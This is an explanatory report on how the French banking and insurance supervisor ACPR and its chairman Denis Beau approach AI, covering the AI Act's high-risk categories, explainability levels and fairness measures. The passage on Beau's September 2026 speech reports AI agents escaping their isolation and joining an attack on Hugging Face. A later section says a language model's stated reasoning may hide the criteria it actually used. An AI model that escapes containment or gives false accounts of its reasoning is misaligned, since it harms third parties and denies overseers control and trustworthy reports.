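# Denis Beau and the ACPR on governing AI in banking and insurance

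## Denis Beau, the ACPR and the rules that apply to AI

Denis Beau is First Deputy Governor of the Banque de France, the French central bank, and designated chairman of the Autorité de contrôle prudentiel et de résolution (ACPR), the French supervisor of banks and insurers, which operates with the Banque de France. *Artificial intelligence* (2020), an ACPR press release, lists the ACPR's tasks as supervising the two sectors, protecting their customers, acting against money laundering and the financing of terrorism (AML-CFT) and dealing with failing firms. Beau already holds the chair; he is called "designated" because French law gives it to the Governor of the Banque de France or to a deputy governor whom the Governor designates. He held both offices on 9 September 2026, when he last spoke at length about AI.

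Banks use AI to judge whether a borrower will repay, insurers use it to set prices, and both use it to spot fraud and suspicious payments. Beau's statements about AI matter because he chairs the ACPR, which expects to examine these systems. The legal obligations come from European and French law, not from his statements or the papers that ACPR staff publish for comment.

### What Beau has said, and when

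Beau told a Paris audience on 11 December 2024 that there was "no cause for alarm" (*Mastering AI in the financial sector*, 2024). He said firms could handle most AI risks with their existing risk management, though some technical problems, such as explainability and fairness, were new. He also asked firms to volunteer for joint work on methods. He repeated the message in *The foundations of trustworthy AI in the financial sector* (2025), a speech given on 4 February 2025, days before the international AI summit in Paris. He added that regulating AI risks is good for European competitiveness in the long run because innovation does not last without trust, an opinion he admitted might seem iconoclastic.

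How to supervise AI became the main question in Beau's *A compass to guide us toward intelligent AI supervision* (2025), presented in Lisbon on 27 October. His fullest legal account is *Implementing effective surveillance of AI in the financial sector* (2025), an article published that November in a French journal of legal philosophy.

By September 2026 Beau's tone on cyberattacks had changed. In *Intelligence artificielle* (2026), a speech to securities lawyers in Paris, he recalled that AI agents from OpenAI had escaped their isolation that summer and that nearly 700 of them had joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He said existing rules are probably not enough for the most advanced models. The ACPR was therefore pressing internationally for gradual release, early access for trusted partners only, and independent testing capacity. He still described supervising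 AI in lending and insurance as a natural extension of the ACPR's work.

In the same speech he cited a 2025 ACPR survey that found nearly all banks and insurers had AI in production. He had also given this result in Lisbon, along with the firms' stated aims of efficiency, better customer service and better risk management. He gave no percentage either time. A firm with one AI tool for reading documents counts towards "nearly all" as much as a firm that scores every loan application with AI.

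### The 2020 discussion paper

Most of what the ACPR now expects of firms goes back to a June 2020 paper, *Governance of artificial intelligence algorithms in the financial sector*, which built on a first paper in 2018 about the challenges of AI for finance. Between March 2019 and May 2020, the ACPR held workshops with volunteer firms, each on specific uses of AI. It chose three heavily regulated areas: AML-CFT, customer protection, and internal models, which are a firm's own models for calculating the capital it must hold against its risks. Academics and foreign supervisors also contributed.

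Three staff members, Laurent Dupont, Olivier Fliche and Su Yang, wrote the paper. The ACPR took comments on it until 4 September 2020. By July 2026, Fliche was the ACPR's director for innovation, data and technological risks and was still working on the subject.

The paper puts forward four technical principles for an algorithm:

- **Data management:** the data going in are sound, and the firm handles them lawfully and fairly.
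- **Performance:** the algorithm does its job well, by measures that suit the job.
- **Stability:** its behaviour does not shift unexpectedly over time.
- **Explainability:** people can understand its results, to a depth that the paper grades in four levels.

There are also governance principles, which cover an algorithm's design, its place in the firm's processes, its permanent supervision and its periodic inspection.

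None of this binds a firm, because it comes from discussion papers. The ACPR's *Encadrement et surveillance de l'IA dans le secteur financier* (2026), the slides of a meeting with the industry on 1 July 2026, describes the format as a way to develop analysis on points where no official position exists yet, and to discuss it with those concerned. A firm that departs from such a paper has broken no rule by doing so, though it may still have broken the law that the paper interprets. In February 2025 Beau likewise referred to the ACPR's past "proposals" on explainability and said that it would eventually have to establish a doctrine on that topic and on fairness. The ACPR opened a consultation on a fairness paper in July 2026 and planned one on explainability for the following winter, both also non-binding.

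### Two sets of rules

Two bodies of law apply to AI in banking and insurance. The older one consists of the sectoral rules, the banking and insurance laws that aim to keep firms solvent and the financial system stable, and to protect customers. These rules apply whatever technology a firm uses, so they covered AI before there were laws specifically about it. Beau cites the EU capital rules (the CRR and CRD for banks, Solvency II for insurers), which treat IT risks, including those of AI, as operational risks. The way a firm manages these risks can affect its capital. He also cites DORA, a 2022 EU regulation on digital resilience, which covers AI-related cyber risk.

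The ACPR already has the power to examine any AI system that threatens a firm's solvency or its customers, but it has hardly used that power. Beau writes that these algorithms are "currently not subject to very comprehensive oversight", and according to the ACPR slides, the authority has the powers but does not yet use them.

The newer body of law is the AI Act, the 2024 EU regulation that sets rules for AI systems in all sectors. It is a product safety law that protects health, safety and fundamental rights. It regulates individual systems according to the use their makers intend, whereas the sectoral rules govern institutions and how they are run. Its strictest requirements for permitted uses apply to high-risk systems. In finance, these are systems used to assess the creditworthiness of individuals, or to assess risk and set prices for individuals in life and health insurance.

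Those two phrases are open to interpretation. The European Commission is consulting on draft guidelines about them, which the ACPR summarised for firms in July 2026. Under the draft, only a system's intended purpose determines whether it is high-risk, so a bank cannot take a credit-scoring system out of that category by having an employee approve each decision. Splitting the work among several systems does not help either, because the draft treats a combination that significantly influences a decision about a person as one system. The table shows how the draft and the Act classify some common uses.

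| Use | High-risk? | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding whether an individual is creditworthy | Yes | AI Act |
| Setting only the price of credit, such as the interest rate | No | Draft guidelines |
| Detecting fraud, where that is the system's primary purpose in lending | No | AI Act and draft guidelines |
| Internal models used only to calculate capital | No | Draft guidelines |
| Pricing or risk assessment in life or health insurance | Yes | AI Act |
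| The same, in a system that mainly detects fraud | Yes | Draft guidelines |
| The same, for loan insurance, personal pensions or long-term care cover | Yes | Draft guidelines |
| The same, for insurance-based investment products | No | Draft guidelines |
| Business lending, AML-CFT, automated trading, home and car insurance | No | Outside the two uses |

A system that only sets the interest rate on a personal loan is not on the AI Act's list, but one that only sets the premium on a life policy is. The areas in the last row matter more for the ACPR's workload. Beau points out that AI in those areas could do serious damage to firms, customers or the whole financial system, and concludes that the ACPR must supervise a wider range of systems than the Act lists. According to the July slides, the Act's two areas are also not where firms use AI most today.

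Firms also have more time to meet the high-risk requirements for these uses, which were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay that would depend on technical standards being ready, but on 7 May 2026 the European Parliament and the member states reached a political agreement on a fixed date, 2 December 2027. The amending regulation has been in force since 27 July 2026, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (*The National Law Review*, July 2026). Some obligations were not delayed. Since 2 August 2026, for instance, chatbot providers have had to make sure that people know they are dealing with an AI system.

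### One reading for both

A bank that scores borrowers with AI may thus have to comply with both bodies of law for the same system. The extra work depends on how far the requirements overlap. The European Banking Authority (EBA) and its insurance counterpart, EIOPA, have been comparing them line by line, which is known as mapping. In Lisbon, Beau called the first findings reassuring because they showed no major contradiction. In his article the following month, he went further and called the two sets of requirements very similar, even where their stated aims differ. For insurance, he cited an EIOPA opinion that found only two minor differences. The administrative duties differ, and the sectoral rules scale their demands to the risk of the particular system.

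Beau bases the main argument of the Lisbon speech on this overlap. He said supervisors should avoid a literal interpretation of the texts and prefer a "convergent and constructive one", in which they look for what a firm needs to report, and a supervisor needs to verify, only once.

Beau gives the example of the risk management system, which the AI Act requires for high-risk AI systems and which banks already have under sectoral law. The Act also lets firms build its requirements into the procedures that other EU law requires. Beau concludes that supervisors should ask firms to add only what is new in the Act, such as managing the risks of discrimination and of algorithms too opaque to understand. A bank that meets the governance requirements of the CRR and CRD, and the cyber requirements of DORA, would count as meeting the matching parts of the AI Act. The supervisors concerned would then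 share information instead of repeating each other's checks.

Checks designed to keep a bank solvent may miss harm to the people it turns away. A model can predict defaults well enough to satisfy a capital supervisor and still treat one group of applicants unfairly. Beau's version addresses this concern fairly well, because he includes discrimination among the things that still need to be added.

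The second of EIOPA's differences is harder to overcome. If sectoral rules require less of a system that poses little risk to the firm, a small lender's scoring tool may satisfy them with light controls. The AI Act classifies the same tool as high-risk because of its purpose. Treating the sectoral check as sufficient would then mean accepting weaker controls than the Act requires, unless the supervisor examines how demanding that check was.

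The Act supports this argument more clearly in some places than in others. Besides the clause on risk management, it accepts a financial institution's compliance with sectoral governance rules in place of most of the quality management system it would otherwise require. Elsewhere, as Beau acknowledges, the Act does not explain how it fits with sectoral rules. The Commission is supposed to do that in guidelines, which he expected "in the coming months" when he spoke in Lisbon. Eight months later, the ACPR had still not reported their publication. For now, the constructive reading is the stated preference of one national supervisor's chairman, and a firm that relied on it alone would be taking a risk.

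### Does a regression count as AI?

The constructive reading helps only a firm that knows the AI Act applies to its system, and this is not always clear. Many lenders score applicants with logistic regression, a statistical method far older than current AI. It adds up an applicant's characteristics, each with a fixed weight, and converts the total into a probability of default. If that counts as an AI system, the high-risk requirements will cover any scorecard a bank puts into service from 2 December 2027. Under the Act's transitional rule, they will not cover a scorecard already in use before then unless its design changes significantly afterwards. If logistic regression is not AI, the high-risk rules will not apply to old or new scorecards.

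In July 2026, the ACPR told firms that the Act's seven-criterion definition of AI is of little practical use and that the Commission's February 2025 guidelines are ambiguous on linear and logistic regression. It said this left everyone involved, including supervisors, uncertain. The EBA, EIOPA and the European Central Bank had tried and failed to get the Act changed through the 2026 amendment. They then turned to the consultation on the high-risk guidelines, hoping to get a change to the Act's list of high-risk uses, which the Commission can update.

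### Parliament has not yet designated the ACPR

The AI Act requires each country to name its market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that check whether AI systems comply. The French government has chosen the ACPR for the two financial uses, and the ACPR has been preparing for the role for some time. In late 2023, it and the AMF, the French markets regulator, asked a legal committee of the Paris financial centre for a report on AI. Redon-Magloire (2025) discusses that report from the insurance side in *Rapport du HCJP du 20 juin 2025*. The ACPR has also set up an internal task force drawn from all its business lines.

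The designation requires a statute, which Parliament had not passed as of early December 2026. The government put it in a bill adapting French law to EU law, known as a DDADUE bill. The bill had 70 articles when it reached the Sénat, the upper house, in November 2025. Senators adopted their version, the Sénat's *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne* (2026), at first reading on 18 February 2026. In July the ACPR was still warning on the opening slide of its industry meeting that Parliament had yet to approve its role.

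The government has since started a second bill, which the economy minister presented to the cabinet on 25 November, according to the Élysée's *Compte rendu du Conseil des ministres du 25 novembre 2026* (2026). On 3 December, actuEL DJ's *Un nouveau Dadue, au contenu riche et à l'avenir incertain* (2026) reported that the earlier bill had still not been adopted and that the new one, with 52 articles, also deals with the AI Act. Vie publique's official file, *Projet de loi portant diverses dispositions d'adaptation au droit de l'Union européenne*, listed no parliamentary steps when the bill went to cabinet.

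In December 2024 Beau said that the ACPR "should be" responsible for enforcing the Act. In September 2026 he said that it will supervise high-risk systems in finance from December 2027, without mentioning that the legislature had not yet voted on the bill that would give it this role. He may well prove right. Firms gain little from the delay, because an EU regulation applies directly. The high-risk requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 whether or not France has named an authority to check compliance, and the ACPR's sectoral powers do not depend on the bill.

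## Explainability: how much explanation, and for whom

The ACPR (2021) defines explainability as the ability to make people understand how an algorithm works or the result it gives. This is broad enough to cover both a supervisor who checks a bank's loan scoring system and needs to know how it works, and a customer who is refused a loan and may want to know why the system marked the application down.

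*Governance of Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Dupont, Fliche and Yang, 2020), a non-binding discussion paper published in English, is the most detailed account of explainability by ACPR staff. They consider explainability the principle that most distinguishes AI from traditional business processes, and they separate it from transparency, auditability and interpretability. Transparency means access to the source code and the resulting model, and a system without such access is a black box. Auditability means that someone can in practice evaluate the algorithm by analysing and testing it. Some researchers use "explainability" for a technical account that suits an auditor and "interpretability" for a plainer one that suits the person affected, while others treat the words as synonyms. Dupont, Fliche and Yang found no consensus and used "explainability" for both.

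The difference between explainability and transparency matters most in practice. A bank that gave a rejected applicant its source code would be transparent, but it would not have explained why it rejected the application.

### Four levels of explanation

The authors grade explanations by depth, on a scale of four levels:

1. Observation covers what the algorithm is for and, in outline, how it works. A firm can get there by watching which outputs follow from which inputs, or by writing an information sheet on the algorithm, the model and the data. Nobody has to open the code.
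2. Justification covers why the algorithm produces a result, in general or in one case. The firm can simplify material from levels 3 and 4, perhaps adding a counterfactual ("with a smaller loan, the answer would have been yes"). Or it can train the model to give reasons along with its predictions.
3. Approximation covers how the algorithm works, usually by inference. Analysts apply explanatory methods to the model and study how its parts fit together.
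4. Replication covers how to prove that the algorithm works correctly. This takes a line-by-line review of the code, a full analysis of the datasets and an examination of the model and its parameters.

A level describes an explanation rather than a model, so the same model can be explained at different levels. A decision tree, which sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no questions, is one of the easiest models to understand. A firm can explain one at level 4 by setting out every branch, or at level 1 by stating only that it is a decision tree and listing its inputs. The level 1 explanation may be enough where the recipient does not need the details or must not have them.

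The aim of level 4 is to reproduce the model's behaviour exactly. This is possible even when nobody can fully understand the model's inner workings, as with many deep neural networks. But it is hard to achieve, because even a simple logistic regression uses several outside software libraries, and reviewers cannot read the code of those that are closed-source.

Dupont (2020) summarised the 26 written replies to the ACPR's consultation in *Gouvernance des algorithmes d'intelligence artificielle dans le secteur financier*. Respondents broadly accepted the levels, but many had trouble telling level 2 from level 3, since a firm may produce a level 2 explanation by simplifying a level 3 one. Some thought level 4 was closer to a software test or an audit trail than to an explanation. A few asked why the levels were ranked when they seemed to complement each other.

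That last doubt seems right. An auditor's level-3 file is not a better version of a level-2 explanation, and a customer who receives one probably cannot use it. The original authors concede in a footnote that measuring an explanation's quality on a single scale is "an over-simplification". They meant the scale to help in choosing a target, alongside a fuller analysis.

### Who is asking, and what could go wrong

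The level of explanation a firm needs depends mainly on who receives it and on how risky it is to hand an AI system some or all of a process that people used to control. Customers need simple reasons they can follow, staff who monitor a system need to know whether it is doing its job, and auditors need a technically accurate account of how it works. Dupont and colleagues applied both criteria to four uses that financial firms had already deployed.

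| Use of AI | Recipient | Risk | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposing a claims payment | Customer | Dissatisfaction | 1 |
| Proposing a claims payment | Internal control | Operational and financial risk, breach of contract | 2 |
| Proposing a claims payment | Auditor | Same as for internal control | 3 |
| Prefilling an insurance quote | Customer | Misinformation, failure to inform, discrimination | 2 |
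| Prefilling an insurance quote | Internal control or internal auditor | Same as for the customer | 3 |
| Internal model | Validation team | Wrong solvency figures, non-compliance | 4 |
| Internal model | Management body | Same as for the validation team | 2 |
| Alerts for freezing assets | Compliance analyst | None, if the analyst works as before | 1 |
| Alerts for freezing assets | Internal control | Missed or false alerts, non-compliance | 2 |
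| Alerts for freezing assets | Auditor | Same as for internal control | 3 |

The internal model is the clearest example of how the explanation required depends on who receives it. The people who validate the model must be able to prove that it works, because an error would misstate the firm's solvency. The management body approves the same model based on a level-2 explanation.

Two of the entries look too low. A policyholder whose insurer offers less than expected for a flooded kitchen will want to know why, and level 1 does not cover that. One respondent to the consultation made the same point and proposed level 2.

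The other is the analyst who reviews asset-freezing alerts. According to the table, level 1 is enough only if the analyst makes the same checks as before the firm introduced the AI. If the firm bought the system to save analysts' time, they may not keep making all those checks for long. Respondents suggested level 3, so that analysts could see which variables had triggered an alert and concentrate on those. One respondent wanted level 4, and also noticed that the table left out several interested parties, including the bank's customers and the French financial intelligence unit, Tracfin.

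### A home-insurance quote

The second use in the table comes from a workshop with an insurer that wanted to sell home insurance to people who already held another policy, such as car insurance. Its system filled in a quote before the customer had answered any questions. It used neighbourhood statistics about housing and household income, the size and outline of the building, and the customer's postal and email addresses. It predicted in turn whether the home was a house or a flat, whether the customer owned or rented it, the number of rooms, whether the customer would want cover for valuables, and the year of construction, using each prediction to help make the next.

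Allowing an error of one room, 90% of the predictions for the first three items were correct. The remaining errors matter more than they would in ordinary marketing, because a customer who overlooks a wrong entry and signs has made a false declaration to the insurer, and the two may then dispute who was responsible. The insurer therefore added a pop-up window that told customers to check the details and correct them.

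The insurer also changed how it offered cover for valuables. At first it ticked that option on every quote, and 60% of customers unticked it. Some of the other 40% presumably wanted the cover and some had not noticed the box. The insurer then used the model's prediction to decide whether to tick it.

EU law on insurance distribution requires a seller to explain why a product suits the customer's needs, so the table gives the customer a level-2 explanation. The insurer in the workshop saw little need to explain individual predictions to customers and thought it more useful to ask them explicitly to check the predictions. It had a point for this system, since someone who lives in a three-room flat can correct "five-room house" without knowing how the model arrived at it. But asking customers to check a prediction doesn't replace the duty to explain why the policy suits them.

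The insurer did think the teams monitoring the system needed explanations, especially of its errors. The workshop never tried to produce explanations for internal control or audit, so this case did not test the level 3 proposed in the table.

### What a good explanation costs

Dupont and colleagues list seven properties of an ideal explanation. It is accurate, comprehensive, comprehensible to its recipient, concise, actionable (someone can use it, for example to overrule a decision), robust when data change or contain errors, and reusable (the firm can adapt it to different recipients). No explanation can fully have all seven, since one that covers every reason for a credit score, for example, will rarely be concise. Dupont and colleagues suggest using the list to compare explanation methods for a particular task.

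Choosing an explainable model can also mean weaker performance, because the models that predict best are often the hardest to explain. In another workshop, a bank compared its traditional credit scores with a machine-learning model that combined many decision trees. It used the Gini score, which measures how well a model separates borrowers who default from those who repay. For household equipment loans, the new model gained only a few percentage points, though even that could cut expected losses significantly. Where the old scores had been weak, the gain reached 23 points. A firm that wants to keep a simple model therefore has to measure how much predictive performance it would lose.

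A lender can sometimes avoid most of the choice between accuracy and explainability. In another workshop, a consulting firm kept a logistic regression to score borrowers and used a complex model only to find where the regression went wrong. In the case studied, 20% of the population accounted for 80% of the prediction error. An expert then wrote a limited number of rules for those groups. The Gini score typically improved by about 5%, and staff could still trace every result to the regression or to a rule.

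### Beau's three audiences

In his November 2025 article, Beau again discussed what explanation each audience needs, but did not use the four levels. He wrote that day-to-day users must understand a system and its limits well enough to avoid both "systemic mistrust and blind trust". Controllers and auditors need more advanced technical and functional explanations to assess performance, reliability and compliance. Customers who deal directly with an algorithm must have a guaranteed right to an explanation of the decision or offer they receive.

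For users, Beau's standard seems more demanding than the 2020 table. An analyst with only an information sheet may know that a system produces many false alerts, but cannot tell whether the alert on the screen is false. The easiest responses are then to trust every alert or to distrust them all. Beau's standard fits better with the view of the respondents who wanted analysts to see the reasons for each alert.

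Beau does not say how to test whether an explanation has worked. Researchers have tried to develop such a test in several experiments, but the results are not encouraging.

### Explanations that experts could not produce

In June and July 2021 the ACPR held a Tech Sprint, a competition in which teams of professionals and students tried to explain credit-risk models. Four lenders, BPCE, Crédit Mutuel Arkéa, Société Générale and Younited Credit, worked with the ACPR on nine models. The teams could not see the models or the data behind them. They could only submit borrowers' details and see the risk estimates that came back, as an outside auditor facing a black box might.

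Dupont (2022), in *ACPR Tech Sprint on the explainability of artificial intelligence*, reports that the most prominent method was SHAP, which calculates how much each variable contributed to a prediction. It produces clear charts but takes a lot of computing time. Many teams also trained a surrogate, a simpler model that imitates the original. Surrogates built around a single case can misrepresent the original model when that model's behaviour is nonlinear or discontinuous.

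The number of variables affected how hard a model was to explain more than the type of model did. The models used between 7 and 322 variables, while the research Dupont cites recommends showing people three to five ideas at once, and never more than seven. Models from a supposedly simpler family could be as hard to explain as more complex ones. A supervisor would therefore be wrong to treat a firm more leniently because of the type of model it used.

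The organisers had also planted a bias in one of two otherwise identical models by adding to its training data extra cases of borrowers who defaulted without any earlier banking incident. The teams were skilled and had good tools, but they could not identify this difference in sessions of only two days. An inspector with access to both datasets could have found it by counting, which is a reason for the ACPR to ask for the data as well as the explanation.

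Dupont also raises a problem that better software will not fix. People expect an explanation to give causes, but these models learn only associations. A customer who hears that the length of the loan counted against the application may conclude that a shorter loan would be safer, when the past data show only that longer loans were associated with higher risk.

### Explanations that made customers more trusting

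French insurance law requires anyone who advises a customer on a life-insurance contract to justify the advice based on that customer's situation. According to slides from Télécom Paris (2023), prepared with the ACPR, the rule is meant to help customers understand the advice and trust it as much as it deserves, and to make distributors more responsible for what they sell.

The two institutions tested the first two aims with Robex, a simplified online adviser built for the purpose. According to the ACPR's *La motivation du conseil par les robo-advisors* (2023), 256 people, most of them financial novices, took part in eight groups. Four groups got sound advice, and four got advice that was too risky or too cautious for them. Within each set of four, one group saw a chart linking their characteristics to the recommended risk, one could change their answers and see how the advice changed, one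 read the explanation as a text-message conversation, and one got no explanation.

Explanations did not significantly improve people's understanding or their ability to follow good advice and reject bad advice. The conversational version made people trust bad advice more. Participants with less education understood the unsuitable proposals less well and were more inclined to accept them. Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) published the full study as *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*.

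With about 32 people per group, the experiment could have missed a modest gain in understanding. The result on trust is harder to dismiss. It is also a problem for the four-level scale, which ranks explanations by depth, because wording and layout can matter as much. The conversation contained the same information as the chart, so the scale would put both at the same level, yet only the conversation misled people.

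A larger British experiment supports the same conclusion. In *Credit where credit is due*, a research note published by the UK's Financial Conduct Authority, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 adults to judge fictional credit decisions, some of them wrong. Those who saw more of the algorithm's inner workings felt more confident about challenging it but were, on average, worse at judging its decisions. People who saw only an overview of the data available to the algorithm did best overall. They were better at catching flaws in its logic, though worse at noticing that it had used incorrect data. Every group received some explanation, so the experiment cannot show whether people would have done even better without one.

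Explanations do not seem to sway real customers much either. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a randomised trial on a leading French online adviser, covering 4,645 savings contracts. Some clients saw a chart of the typical characteristics of people with their recommended risk profile. They accepted the recommendation about as often as clients who saw no explanation. This suggests that explanations may not help a firm sell. It is weaker evidence about customer protection, since a client who understands the advice and turns it down has been well served.

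Explanations may still serve the third aim of the French rule, holding distributors responsible, even if customers understand little of them, because a supervisor can also check the written reasons. But a firm that wants to protect its customers should test its explanations on real people, including in cases where the system is wrong. In the British experiment, asking customers whether they found an explanation helpful would have given the wrong answer.

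By July 2026 the ACPR had accepted much of this. In its slides, it distinguishes between producing an explanation and how a particular audience receives it, and says people too often treat the subject as purely technical. It also warns, based on its earlier work, including the Tech Sprint, that explanations can mislead.

### When a language model explains itself

Language models make the problem worse because they can produce a fluent reason for almost anything. Jean-Michel Loubes, a research director at the French computing institute Inria and a guest speaker at the July 2026 meeting, argued that the reasoning a model displays tends to justify its answer after the fact and need not reveal the criteria it used. A lending assistant could recommend a refusal and cite unstable income when the deciding factor was the applicant's address. Loubes also said that training that removes visible stereotypes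 can leave the internal associations behind them intact.

This was his argument, not an ACPR position, but it exposes a gap in the 2020 scale. One of the two routes to level 2 is to train a model to give its own reasons. Dupont and colleagues had already cautioned in an appendix that such reasons do not necessarily reflect how the model works, so a false explanation could qualify as a justification.

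Loubes pointed to research methods that examine a model's internal representations directly. A bank that rents a closed model from a supplier usually cannot use them. It can change one detail of an application and see whether the model's answer changes, which at least tests whether the stated reason matches the model's behaviour. Some respondents to the 2020 consultation had already reported that explaining language software was often of limited use, and that firms checked its results instead.

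The ACPR invited firms to workshops for its planned paper on explainability, starting in the summer of 2026, with each workshop based on AI systems already in production. It aimed to publish the paper between October 2026 and March 2027, and the paper did not appear to be out in early December 2026.

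## Data quality and fair treatment

A firm can clearly explain a decision that it based on bad data. The first technical principle that Dupont and colleagues proposed in 2020 was appropriate data management, which applies at three stages. Input data are the data a firm uses to build an algorithm, including training and test data. A firm cannot manage them properly if the sources are patchy, if someone can tamper with the data, or if it does not control them throughout their life. Pre-processing is what the firm does to the data before training, such as giving rare cases more weight or removing protected variables like sex. Post-processing is what it does to the model's results, such as making them depend less on a sensitive trait. Dupont and colleagues want firms to document all three stages as thoroughly as the rest of the design, so that firms can assess their legal and ethical risks and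 correct biases.

One of their examples is an insurer that uses machine learning to decide whom to approach about a household policy. EU law on insurance distribution lets it select people because they need the cover, but not merely because they can afford it. Need is harder to estimate than ability to pay, so the insurer gathers more data, and the model may then select for wealth without anyone noticing.

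Few firms were looking for such effects in 2020. The ACPR found in its workshops that work on detecting and reducing bias was "at an early stage". Firms analysed fairness no further than they had with older statistical methods, and tended to neglect the risk that a model would reinforce existing biases. Dupont and colleagues attributed this to firms first using AI in less critical processes, where unfairness was less of a danger.

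### How fairness became a separate subject

Five years later, firms had made only modest progress. The ACPR held workshops on fairness with volunteer banks and insurers in the spring and autumn of 2025, and three of its staff drew on them for a July 2026 discussion paper, *Algorithmic fairness in the financial sector* (Chhun, Fliche and Uri, 2026; in French, *L’équité algorithmique dans le secteur financier*). The paper does not express an official ACPR position. It reports that some of the volunteers had run experiments, trained staff or written internal guidelines, but this work was recent and limited. The paper describes these firms as probably among the most advanced, so the rest of the sector had presumably done less. The workshop participants wanted public authorities to clarify the rules.

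Algorithmic fairness means that a system treats individuals or groups without unjustified differences. In his November 2025 article, Beau wrote that "simply prohibiting the use of certain protected variables is not enough" to make an algorithm harmless. He considered lending and insurance pricing particularly difficult because those businesses normally sort customers by risk. An insurer with a monopoly could charge everyone the same premium, but in a competitive market a rival could win its safer customers with a lower price.

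The law allows this sorting within limits. A lender may refuse someone because of income or debt, but not because of a protected characteristic, of which the French penal code lists 26. EU law also covers indirect discrimination, where an apparently neutral rule puts some people at a particular disadvantage without an objective and proportionate justification, even if nobody intended it.

For high-risk systems, Article 10 of the AI Act also requires examining the training, validation and test data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination, and taking measures against them. Chhun and colleagues argue that this duty must also cover the system's results, since data cause discrimination only through the decisions that follow. The capital rules also forbid material bias in a bank's models, but only because a biased model misstates the bank's risk.

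### Disparity, bias and discrimination

People often use these three words interchangeably. Chhun and colleagues define them separately:

- A disparity is a systematic difference between groups in a model's behaviour, results or performance.
- A bias is a disparity that departs from a relevant standard, such as accuracy, quality of service or robustness.
- Discrimination is a bias that is unacceptable given the context, the harm, the rights affected and the law.

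A lender that takes income into account will give lower average scores to a group with lower incomes. This disparity may be legitimate. If the lender's model also wrongly refuses good borrowers more often in that group than in others, it is biased by the standard of accuracy. Statistics can establish the disparity, but someone has to choose the standard and judge whether a departure from it is acceptable. A supervisor makes that judgment according to the law, though a firm may set itself a stricter standard.

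### Why deleting a variable is not enough

A firm that deletes a sensitive trait from its data may leave behind proxies, which are variables or combinations of variables that reveal the trait. Postcode, type of phone and spending habits can correlate strongly with ethnic origin.

At its July 2026 industry meeting, the ACPR presented a motor insurance example, which it credited to a 2024 work by Charpentier. Men made claims slightly more often than women, at 8.94% against 8.20%. A logistic regression estimated claim frequency from other variables, without using gender. With only two variables, the estimates for men and women already differed markedly. With about ten, the model had nearly reconstructed gender. The model was a plain regression, so a firm cannot avoid the problem by staying away from complex AI.

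Some of the ten variables may still be proper to use. Since December 2012, following the EU Court of Justice's Test-Achats judgment, insurers have not been allowed to use gender to set premiums or benefits. Under European Commission guidance, they can still price by engine size, even though men more often drive powerful cars, because engine power directly affects the risk. They cannot price by height, which also tends to separate men from women but has no objective connection with accidents. This test is easy to apply to one variable but much harder to apply to a model that combines dozens, each reasonable on its own.

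Chhun and colleagues interpret the judgment as restricting only the inputs to a pricing model, so men and women can still pay different premiums on average. They also conclude that current French and EU law does not seem to require equal outcomes between groups in any financial use. These are staff interpretations and do not bind any court.

### Three ways to measure fairness

Checking a model's results requires a measure. Chhun and colleagues concentrate on measures that compare groups. The alternative, individual fairness, requires similar people to receive similar treatment, but someone must first define "similar", and the training data must be free of discrimination. For a loan decision, the three main group measures are:

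- Independence: the lender approves the same share of applicants in each group.
- Separation: creditworthy applicants have the same chance of approval in each group, and so do applicants who are not creditworthy.
- Sufficiency: a decision is equally reliable in each group. The same share of approved applicants are creditworthy, and the same share of refused applicants are not.

Consider two groups of 100 applicants. As in the ACPR paper, 80 people in group A and 50 in group B are creditworthy, meaning that they would in fact repay. Suppose that in both groups a model approves 90% of the creditworthy applicants and 20% of the rest.

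| Result | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Creditworthy and approved | 72 | 45 |
| Not creditworthy but approved | 4 | 10 |
| All approvals | 76 | 55 |
| Share of approved applicants who are creditworthy | 94.7% | 81.8% |
| Share of refused applicants who are not creditworthy | 66.7% | 88.9% |

Separation holds because the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others in both groups. Independence fails because the overall approval rate is 76% in group A and 55% in group B. Sufficiency also fails, because an approval is a more reliable sign that an applicant is creditworthy in group A, while a refusal is a more reliable sign that an applicant is not creditworthy in group B.

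In both groups, the model approves 90% of creditworthy applicants and 20% of the others. If a share p of a group is creditworthy, the creditworthy share of its approved applicants is 0.9p ÷ (0.9p + 0.2(1 − p)). This result differs between the groups only because p does.

This is an instance of a general theorem that no realistic model can satisfy even two of the three measures when groups differ in how often they repay. The exceptions are of no use to a lender. A model that never made a mistake would satisfy separation and sufficiency, and a lottery would satisfy independence and separation.

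This conflict was central to a well-known dispute over COMPAS, a tool some US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated 45% of Black defendants as high-risk, against 23% of white defendants. The tool's defenders replied that a high-risk rating was about equally reliable for both groups. Both sides could be right, because ProPublica was measuring separation and the defenders were measuring sufficiency.

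### Who pays for each choice

The next table compares the example above with two cases from the ACPR paper. To achieve independence, the lender approves 60 people in each group. To achieve sufficiency, it approves 80 in group A and 40 in group B, and 95% of the approved applicants in each group are creditworthy.

| Measure satisfied | Good borrowers refused in A | Good borrowers refused in B | Bad loans in A | Bad loans in B |
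|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | 20 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Separation | 8 | 5 | 4 | 10 |
| Sufficiency | 4 | 12 | 4 | 2 |

The totals are not comparable because the three cases assume models of different accuracy. The independence case even assumes a lender that can rank its applicants perfectly. But the table shows where the errors fall.

Under independence, the lender turns down borrowers in group A who would have repaid. It also makes ten bad loans in group B, which hurt the borrowers too if they cannot manage the debt.

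Sufficiency protects the lender, but 24% of good borrowers in group B are refused, against 5% in group A. It can also widen an existing gap. Chhun and colleagues suggest comparing the gap in a model's results with the gap in the underlying data. Here the groups differ by 30 percentage points in creditworthiness, while the approval gap is 21 points in the separation example and 40 points under sufficiency.

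Separation gives good borrowers the same chance of approval whatever their group, though approved borrowers in group B default more often. The larger difficulty is that when risk differs between groups, a lender usually needs a different cut-off score for each, so two people with the same estimated risk can get different decisions because of their group. That is close to what discrimination law forbids. An insurer that used customers' gender to correct its premiums would presumably breach the Test-Achats rule, even if its aim was fairness.

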